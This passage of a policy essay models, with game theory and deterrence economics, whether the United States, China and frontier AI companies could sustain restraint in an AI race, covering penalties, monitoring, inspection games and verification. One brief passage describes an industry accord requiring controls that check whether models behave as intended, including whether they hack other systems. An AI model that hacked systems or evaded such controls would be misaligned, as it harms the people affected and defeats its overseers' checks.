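*W*/(*W* + *D*)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Since Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, the post concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the standards of the people building AI, though those people don't sign treaties. One reader also objected that *W* could be far larger than the post assumes, because a leader might expect superintelligence to bring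 a much longer life. The post's author doubted that heads of government think this way but allowed that heads of AI companies might.

The post adds that, strictly speaking, a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply, so the hard part is verification and assurance. The logic is right, but the amount of assurance needed can be very high. Ash's main fear was of losing to a rival. The post shows that this fear can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But the fear does raise how sure each side must be that the other will comply. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will too. If losing is as bad as doom, it needs to be at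 least 80% sure. An expected penalty for building would lower both figures, so a treaty with some enforcement could survive with less trust.

Neither the post nor the paper by Roussel and colleagues has a term for the chance of catching a cheat or for a penalty, although some models of deterrence between governments do include monitoring. Their hopeful results come from increasing the harm of a catastrophe until it deters cheating as a penalty would. This deterrent needs no police or courts, but a catastrophe harms the honest side as much as the cheat, and it deters a government only to the extent that the government expects it.

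### If leaders disagree about the danger

The two countries' leaders don't appear equally worried about the danger from AI. Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, said in September 2026 that his priority was keeping the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Days later he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that July that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Public statements may be bargaining positions and are poor evidence of private beliefs. But if one leader really is much less worried than the other, the hopeful results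 may not hold.

In RAND's model, both countries see the same risk, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. Suppose a sceptical leader puts *c* at 2 and a worried leader puts it at 20, with the other numbers unchanged. The sceptical leader accelerates, because doing so alone gains 14. The worried leader can then expect 24 from staying slow and 40 from following, so both countries race. Raising the worried leader's *c* to 200 wouldn't prevent this, because following a rival that has already accelerated would still gain 16.

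Repeating the game does little to protect the deal either. The sceptic would break it if AGI had more than a 12.5% chance of arriving before the worried country reacted. If the chance of AGI arriving were 10% a month, the worried country would have to notice and respond within about one month, instead of nine.

Disagreement similarly weakens the model of Roussel and colleagues, who leave differing beliefs to future work. If a leader put the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 1% instead of 15%, but expected the same gain in speed, that leader would keep to a mutual pause only if a catastrophe were at least about 38 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times at 15%. A sufficiently worried rival might pause alone in this model, but the sceptic would keep racing.

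Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached much the same conclusion without equations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They warn that the unilateralist's curse may apply, since even responsible governments are likely to disagree about what is safe. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

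Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are in such a race now. They see no clear sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that neither side has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They warn that China might start racing if it became convinced that a race was under way.

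If they are right, the two governments may disagree about the value of the prize as well as the danger. In the RAND example, a country that valued being first at 40 instead of 100 would gain only 4 from its better chance of winning and lose 10 from the race, so it would not start one. It might still join a race that its rival had started. But the model leaves out the cost of the chips, electricity and talent that racing consumes. If that cost were more than 4, the country would stay out even after its rival had accelerated.

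A penalty can restrain a leader who isn't afraid of AI. The sceptic who puts *c* at 2 would keep a deal with a reliable partner if the expected penalty for accelerating were above 14, whereas the worried leader would keep it without one. The two leaders wouldn't have to agree about how dangerous AI is, but the sceptic would have to expect someone to notice a breach and punish it.

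## How detection and penalties change the calculation

A government can fine AI companies, shut them down or imprison their directors, but rival countries have no government above them that could punish them this way. In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) set out the standard way to work out when such threats are enough to deter an offence. He assumed that people choose to break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from obeying. A government can reduce that gain by spending more on police and courts, which raises the chance of catching and convicting offenders, or by changing the size and form of the punishment.

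Suppose a company expects to gain *G* from breaking a rule on AI development, after allowing for the chance that its project fails. With probability *q*, the authorities discover the project in time to stop it. The company then gets nothing from the project and loses *F*. Breaking the rule is worth:

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*

The company has no reason to break the rule when this is zero or less, which means:

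*q* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*)

If *G* is 100 and *F* is 25, the detection probability must be at least 80%. If *F* is 400, 20% is enough.

The condition changes if detection comes too late to take the gain away. In Becker's formula, offenders keep the gain even after a conviction, minus the punishment. Breaking the rule then stops being worthwhile only when *q* is at least *G*/*F*. The table compares the two cases, with *G* set to 100.

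| Loss after detection | Detection probability needed if detection stops the project | Detection probability needed if the company keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | No probability is enough |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 400 | 20% | 25% |

A company that has already secured a gain of 100 would accept a certain loss of 25 in exchange.

Rare, enormous penalties deter companies less in practice than the formula implies, partly because companies can't pay them. Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing 9,900 deters a company as well as a 20% chance of losing 400. That would make large fines a cheap way to enforce a rule, since they cost a government less than inspectors do.

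### The limits of a fine

Frontier AI companies have a lot to lose. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a leaked prospectus described how Anthropic could come to be worth more than $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion would lose everything if the authorities stopped its secret project. If it hoped to gain another $1.4 trillion from the project, a detection probability of 50% would deter it. If it hoped to gain $10 trillion, the probability would have to be about 88%.

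Even these figures are probably too low. Part of a frontier company's value comes from investors' hopes for more advanced AI, and an effective ban would remove that value, so the company would have less to lose. A company close to bankruptcy would have almost nothing to lose.

Delay weakens a penalty too. Suppose a company discounts future losses by 20% a year, and the case against it takes five years. A loss of 400 then counts as 131, and the detection probability needed to deter the company rises from 20% to 43%. The executives who made the decision may also have left by then. A government could avoid much of this delay by acting before the trial, for example by getting a court order to cut off a data centre's power.

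### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in his research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that a higher chance of arrest deters crime more reliably than a harsher sentence. Concentrating police in high-crime places tends to reduce crime, but he found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters many people.

One explanation is that many offenders are impulsive and give little thought to the distant future. But certainty can matter more than severity even to a company that calculates carefully, because early detection takes away the gain and also imposes a loss. If *G* and *F* are both 100 and *q* is 40%, breaking the rule is worth 20. Raising *q* by a tenth, to 44%, lowers this to 12, while raising *F* by a tenth lowers it only to 16.

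Much of the research that Nagin reviewed concerns common crimes by individuals, which happen often enough for researchers to count. Nobody can count secret attempts to build superintelligence in the same way. Companies also have lawyers and planners who can weigh a severe penalty years ahead, so severity may matter more to them than to a burglar. The review is a good reason not to rely on severity alone, but it can't be used to work out what detection probability would deter an AI developer.

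### Passing a law and enforcing it

Insider trading, buying or selling shares on the basis of confidential information, is somewhat closer to the AI case because the offenders are often professionals with a lot to gain. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) covers all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had a law against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. Before 1990, 34 had a law and 9 had prosecuted anyone.

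Bhattacharya and Daouk then looked at each country's cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding its companies' shares. This should fall if investors worry less that insiders will cheat them. After controlling for other influences, they found no change when a country introduced a law, but a significant fall after its first prosecution.

The result suggests that investors pay more attention to enforcement than to the existence of a law. It doesn't show how much insider trading the prosecutions prevented, because the study measured investors' demands, not offences. A government that brings its first case may also be improving its markets in other ways, and statistical controls can miss some of those changes.

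Later research by Laura Nyantung Beny found that countries with stricter insider-trading laws generally have more accurate share prices and shares that are easier to trade, so the content of a law seems to matter as well as its enforcement. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness* covers 48 countries between 1980 and 2003 and reports that the first enforcement of these laws made share prices more informative mainly in developed markets. It failed to do so in countries with poor legal institutions.

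Bhattacharya and Daouk argued in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009) that an unenforced law can be worse than no law. They found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider-trading law but didn't enforce it. An unenforced limit on AI development could also do harm if careful companies obeyed it and fell behind careless ones that didn't.

A first prosecution for insider trading can warn thousands of other traders. But the first successful breach of a ban on superintelligence might be the only one that mattered, so a government would need to show beforehand that it would enforce the ban. It could prosecute lesser offences, such as failing to report a large training run or refusing to admit an inspector. Companies would probably commit these more often, and each case would give other companies a reason to expect to be caught.

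### Whom a rule could reach

A frontier AI project needs many people and companies that would receive only a small share of the gains. Suppose a secret project is worth 100 to its developer, and a chip maker would earn 2 by supplying it. If anyone caught loses 20 and gains nothing, deterring the developer requires a detection probability of about 83%, while deterring the chip maker requires only about 9%.

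The developer could offer to pay more. If it raised the chip maker's gain to 30, the required detection probability would rise to 60%. But this would cost the developer more than a quarter of the prize, and its cloud provider and engineers might want similar payments. None of them could go to court if the developer broke its promise.

Penalties on chip suppliers can also stop a developer that isn't afraid of punishment. A developer that expected success to put it beyond the law might ignore any fine, but it still couldn't train a model without chips. Restricting supply is called deterrence by denial because it discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, whereas fines and prison sentences are deterrence by punishment, which threatens consequences afterwards.

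Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are in a similar position to chip makers. They have many lawful customers, and a provider that could lose its licence to operate would put all of that business at risk by accepting one illegal contract.

The risk of closure might deter investors even without a fine. An investor who put 10 into a secret project, hoping to get 15 back, would gain 5 if it succeeded and lose 10 if the authorities closed it. A one-in-three chance of closure would reduce the expected profit to zero, even if the project was otherwise certain to succeed.

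Engineers can usually earn a good salary elsewhere, so the risk of prison or of losing their careers could easily outweigh a bonus. Executives with large shareholdings are harder to deter. Their company may be able to pay their fines, but they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

Staff can also make detection more likely. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The same arithmetic that made a ban covering 20 potential developers look fragile also makes a secret project look fragile. Independence is again a strong assumption, since a company planning to break the law would tell as few people as possible and choose those who agreed with the plan.

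Some developers depend less on outsiders. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Developers and cloud providers already have many chips, which penalties on new sales wouldn't affect. Engineers who own shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars may also stand to gain far more than a bonus.

### A rule without penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on none of these penalties. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of controls at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

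- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as in many ways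 a positive step towards self-regulation.

The accord may raise the detection probability for safety failures, because an auditor could find problems that a company missed or hid, but it does not increase the loss that follows detection. If *F* were zero, a company would hold back only if detection were certain.

*F* is not quite zero, because a company that broke the accord could lose customers and would still be subject to ordinary law. Duball noted that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, signed the accord and could have provided a stronger penalty, but none of the four layers requires it to stop selling to a company that breaks the accord.

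### Why the accord leaves the race alone

The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development. The economist Li Gan examined this omission in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, the period of fastest progress runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule lengthens that period from 18 months to 69. Three companies each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. When they race, they devote half of it to capability research. Under the common rule that is best for the three companies together, they devote 0.06%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

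The gap comes from how much safety each company demands in return for waiting. The model adds up the monthly rates of danger over the whole period. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers that total by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company accepts it only if the total falls by at least about 8.25 points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest to be first.

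The accord leaves each company free to choose its own speed and doesn't reduce the reward for being first, so in the model the race continues as before. Its audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. But when safety research rises in the model from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power, the companies also race harder and use 75% for capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also applied.

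The model's inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. Because the model assumes a race, it isn't evidence that one is happening. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on those inputs. If racing companies took 36 months, for example, the common rule would lengthen the period to 84 months.

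The common rule in the model has no enforcer either, but the paper's formulas can be used to estimate how much enforcement it would need. If one company secretly used 5% of its computing power for capability research while the other two kept to 0.06%, it would finish in about 33 months and raise its expected payoff by about 70%. Suppose detection would stop the company in time and make it lose everything it could have expected from keeping the rule. A detection probability of about 42% would then cancel the gain. If the company lost only half of that amount, the required probability would be about 59%.

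A government could also reduce the reward for winning, perhaps with a tax. In the model, cutting the prize by two-thirds lengthens the race from 18 months to about 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, without any limit on research. The winner would be selling its product openly, so tax inspectors wouldn't have to find a secret project, but the government would still have to be strong enough to collect the tax.

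## Deterrence between rival governments

The best reason for leaving sanctions out of a model of rival governments is that no court can make the United States or China pay a fine. Subtracting a fine from the payoff of a government that cheats would assume an enforcer that doesn't exist. Any punishment has to come from another government, which will usually lose something by imposing it.

Some threats of punishment are not credible, but this is a reason to treat punishment as a move in the game, not to ignore it. A threat is credible if, once its rival had cheated, a country would do better by carrying it out than by doing nothing. A threat to start a nuclear war over an undeclared data centre is not credible. A threat to restart an AI programme may be, because restarting also protects the country's own position.

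### A game with a credible response

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* builds a game around this test. A leading country and a follower six months behind it consider a 36-month pause in developing more capable AI while they continue safety research. They first agree on how much monitoring to do, and each pays for it. Each then chooses whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. If monitoring reveals a breakout in time, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

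In Gan's example, each of two countries values survival at 1 and full control of AI's strategic benefits at another 4. They share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Country's payoff |
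|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival keeps waiting | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A government gets a higher payoff from advancing than from pausing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6).

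Monitoring helps because the threat to restart is credible. A country that discovers a breakout in time gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. Restarting recovers half of the control, which adds 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The extra development subtracts 0.6, and the added danger to the country's survival subtracts 0.2.

A country that considers a breakout therefore faces a gamble. With probability *q*, its rival finds out in time and it ends up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise it gets 3.2. Keeping the pause is at least as good when:

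*q* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

This is the same condition as for a company whose secret project the authorities can stop, except that the rival's self-interest takes the place of the court. The gain from cheating is 0.7 and the loss after detection is 1.5.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that has these payoffs and calculates correctly, even though a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. It gives little protection against a government that overestimates its chances of escaping notice or values control much more highly. Under Gan's assumptions about monitoring, cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

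The threat can also lose its credibility if racing is too dangerous. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a worse catastrophe made restraint easier. In Gan's game, however, if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, a country that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival from breaking out.

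Gan finds this problem with the higher risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, so the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but a pause is worth less and the countries will pay less to monitor it. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement then fails almost at once.

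### Why the agreement has a clock

Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than that.

Gan assumes that, at the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Monitoring that takes about 31 months on average to find a breakout has a 32% chance of finding one in that time. It costs each country 0.86, leaving 1.64. Both would pay for monitoring with at most about a 49% chance of finding a breakout in time, so neither would pay for the 90% chance needed to cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%.

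The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it gets 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's discoveries, and it has less to pick up as it gets closer. But both countries continue to install chips during the pause. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. The response window therefore shrinks even though the leader's visible lead stays the same.

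| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below about 6.9 months. At month 24, the two countries could still deter a breakout, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. After that, the pause would be scheduled to end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

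These dates also depend on how quickly a country can respond. If it needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. Rivals also have less time if their computing power is similar. A follower six months behind the leader, but with equal computing power, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the countries would not buy at the assumed price but would buy at half that price.

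The agreement in Gan's example is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. It would last until month 25.5 if both countries promised to do the same amount of safety research and could check that they did, because a pause would then be safer and therefore more valuable. A limit on new chips should also help, because the agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Gan's model takes the growth of computing power as given and doesn't test such a limit.

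Almost every number behind these dates is an assumption. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and also chose the cost of monitoring and the risks in the payoff table. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project. The model assumes that there are no false alarms and that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement might hold only until month 12.4. Monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed.

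Gan may overstate the reward for a breakout by assuming that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored a breakout and waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower slows down once it has nothing left to copy. The leader would get there in month 39.6. The follower's breakout would therefore fail even without a response if all that matters is reaching that point first. Gan's assumption is reasonable, however, if a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival.

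### Inspection games

In Gan's model, the two countries settle how much monitoring there will be before either decides whether to cheat. Inspection games, which are models in which one side decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break the rules, show that this order matters.

Suppose an inspection lowers a country's payoff by 0.1 and is certain to reveal a breakout. With Gan's payoffs, a country that catches its rival gains only 0.4, because it gets 1.0 from racing instead of 0.6 from waiting. It will therefore inspect only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that its rival is cheating. If it trusted its rival completely, it would stop inspecting, and the rival would then have a reason to cheat. In the only equilibrium, the country inspects at random 32% of the time and its rival cheats 25% of the time.

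A harsher penalty for cheating wouldn't reduce cheating in this game. The inspecting country would check less often, because fewer inspections would be enough to deter its rival. If the two countries instead committed in advance to slightly more inspection than 32%, the rival would have no reason to cheat. An agreement should therefore fix the schedule and funding of inspections from the start, since a government that has seen years of good behaviour will be tempted to save the money.

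### When the threat of racing is enough

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked whether two AI companies could restrain themselves without government, inspectors or fines. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. If either company goes beyond that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means keeping capability at the safe level as it rises, which slows development without stopping it.

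At full speed, a company's own progress makes its profits grow at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at the smaller rate *β*. Let *λ* be the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing. The results depend on two thresholds:

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| *λ* between the two thresholds | Both racing and pacing |
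| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If both companies race instead of pacing, the growth rate of their profits rises by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard is lower than this, both prefer the race, so neither has a reason to make a deal. The public may feel differently, because the only harm from a disaster in the model is the companies' lost profits. If one company races while its rival's speed stays the same, its growth rate rises by the larger amount (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard is higher than that, racing forever is a mistake even against a rival that races forever.

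Suppose *α* is 0.4 a year, *β* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. The thresholds are then 0.10 and 0.20, which correspond to roughly a 10% and an 18% chance of disaster in a year of racing. If safety advanced faster, with *g* at 0.8, the thresholds would fall to 0.04 and 0.08, because the companies would give up less growth by pacing.

Between the thresholds, the companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the deal. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But they could also start out racing and continue, since neither could get the better outcome by slowing down on its own.

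The threat works less well when companies can hide their progress. In another version of the model, a company's internal AI becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay of *L*. A cheat can therefore build up a lead before its rival reacts. If the hazard above the safe level is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's condition for the longest delay at which pacing survives simplifies to:

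(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

In this formula, *r* is the rate at which the companies discount future profits, *a* is *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*, and *b* is *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The left side is the value of racing against a rival that paces until it notices and then races too. The right side is the value of pacing forever. The table shows the formula's results for the same illustration, with *r* at 0.3 a year.

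| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | Pacing survives any delay |

A small change in the hazard greatly changes how much secrecy the deal can survive. If companies disagree about the danger, the least worried one is the most tempted to cheat, and its rivals would need to see its progress soonest. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models before a company deploys them. This gives companies a selfish reason to admit evaluators, as they have begun to do.

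The players in this model are companies that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The main obstacle is that no lead in the model is ever decisive. A company that falls behind continues to earn money and can always respond by racing. A government that expects, as Aschenbrenner does, that a rival's lead would bring military dominance can't count on being able to respond.

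Governments may also regard a rival's companies as part of its military strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which applies theories of international relations to competition over AI, points out that Chinese military researchers linked Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go to American capabilities more broadly. An agreement that covered only military laboratories would therefore do little to reassure Beijing, and one that also covered companies would give inspectors access to many more places.

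### What inspectors might learn

Both models leave out an important risk of inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who checks that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also discover which military programs run there, or how an enemy could disable it. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges this argument but counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

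Adding a security loss from inspections to Gan's example would shorten the agreement or prevent it. At the start of the pause, the agreement is worth 1.64 to each country after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for a race, so a country would refuse to sign if inspection exposed secrets worth more than 0.64 to it. That margin falls to 0.30 by month 12 and 0.04 by month 18, so a security loss of 0.30 would end the agreement after about a year instead of at month 18.9. Cheaper inspections might not help if they saved money by letting inspectors go anywhere and copy anything.

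The difficulty of verifying compliance is a better argument that a treaty is impossible than the absence of a world government. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI in San Francisco in 2023, a critic told Fox News that any deal would be unenforceable because each country would have to monitor the other's military software, which neither was likely to allow. That is a serious problem for a rule about how armed forces may use AI. A limit on the size of training runs might require less access, because inspectors could measure how much computing a site does without reading all of its software, though how much less depends on the technical means of detection.

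Some agreements might survive with little inspection. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which a lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the lagging country can resume racing. A promise of money might be less convincing, because the leader could stop paying once its rival had fallen too far behind to threaten it. A 2022 draft, *IAEA Solution*, found that such pacts can hold even when neither side can verify compliance.

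When the prize for winning is large, though, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. This is plausibly because a distant laggard can't threaten the leader, while a close one would rather try to win. The leader would also have to choose carefully what to share, because discoveries that helped the laggard build frontier AI would shorten the response window in Gan's model. Medical or energy research would be safer to share, provided the laggard valued it enough.

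### Sanctions short of racing

Restarting a race is an awkward punishment because it ends the pause that the agreement was meant to protect. Sanctions could punish a country that cheats while the other keeps its programme paused. Suppose that imposing sanctions lowers a country's payoff by 0.3 in Gan's example, and that the rival returns to the agreement if they succeed. If the country would have no time to restart its programme after sanctions failed, they are better than racing only if they have at least a 37% chance of success. If it would have time, 20% is enough. Slow sanctions are therefore risky when the response window is short. Gan's model doesn't include this option, because a country that starts a breakout can't abandon it.

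In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose using trade to reach an agreement. They argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or restricting trade, to encourage a mutual deal.

Gan's model gives some support to both parts of this argument. Its baseline example assumes equal shares of control for the two countries, and the agreement holds until month 18.9. If the leader's share were 60%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would hold only until month 2.9. If the follower also lost trade worth 0.5 whenever it refused the agreement or the leader caught it cheating, the same formulas imply that the agreement would hold for more than 16 months. This calculation assumes that the leader would carry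 out its threat to restrict trade and that the follower couldn't retaliate.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul (2026) estimated that cutting economic ties with China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. His estimate is for a sharp or complete break, so partial restrictions should cost less, but they would also put less pressure on Beijing.

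China can also retaliate. It is a major supplier of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and new supplies from elsewhere could take years to reach the market, according to Fortune (2025). According to Inside Retail, China has tightened its licensing of rare earths since October 2025 and passed laws to punish foreign organisations that move supply chains out of the country. It has also banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding, which weakens any threat to withhold those chips.

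Washington's recent conduct gives Beijing further reason to doubt the threat. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting a trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Sarah Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) describes how the administration let the chip makers Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the revenue, then approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip in December. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return.

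These decisions do not prove that Washington would ignore a breakout, since a government might tolerate spying to protect trade but still accept large losses to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive military advantage. But Washington would have to persuade Beijing beforehand that it would accept those losses, and its record makes that harder. Congress could make the threat more believable by passing a law that imposed the restrictions automatically after a breach, although a later Congress could repeal it.

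Businesses can also weaken sanctions by finding ways around them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, argues that entrenched commercial links defeated trade pressure such as tariffs, but that cooperation on AI could succeed if governments act before similar workarounds develop. Restrictions on a few specialised products may be harder to avoid than a general tariff. But a country that already has enough chips for a secret project can withstand a cut-off for some time. Sanctions against nuclear programmes have had mixed results, and they might have less time to work against a breakout in AI.

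The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as cheating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposed that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as unusual growth in computing use or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If those signs appeared, both countries would have to slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. With clear triggers, the governments might spend less time arguing about whether a breach had occurred.

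A sanction deters cheating only if it depends on what the other country does. If Washington restricts chip sales to China whether or not Beijing holds back, the restrictions may slow Chinese AI, but they give Beijing no reason to keep an agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly. To deter cheating, Washington would need to do some of both, offering to relax certain controls while China complied and being ready to restore them if it didn't. Under Amodei's plan, Washington would keep the chip restrictions while asking China to cooperate, so it would need some other reward for compliance or penalty for cheating.

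## Whether secret AI development could be detected in time

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time was enough to deter one. Nobody knows whether real monitoring could reach that level, because no country has monitored an agreement of this kind. Any estimate has to draw on how visible frontier development is, designs for inspection, and experience with export controls on AI chips.

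### What makes frontier development visible

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. According to the United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits.

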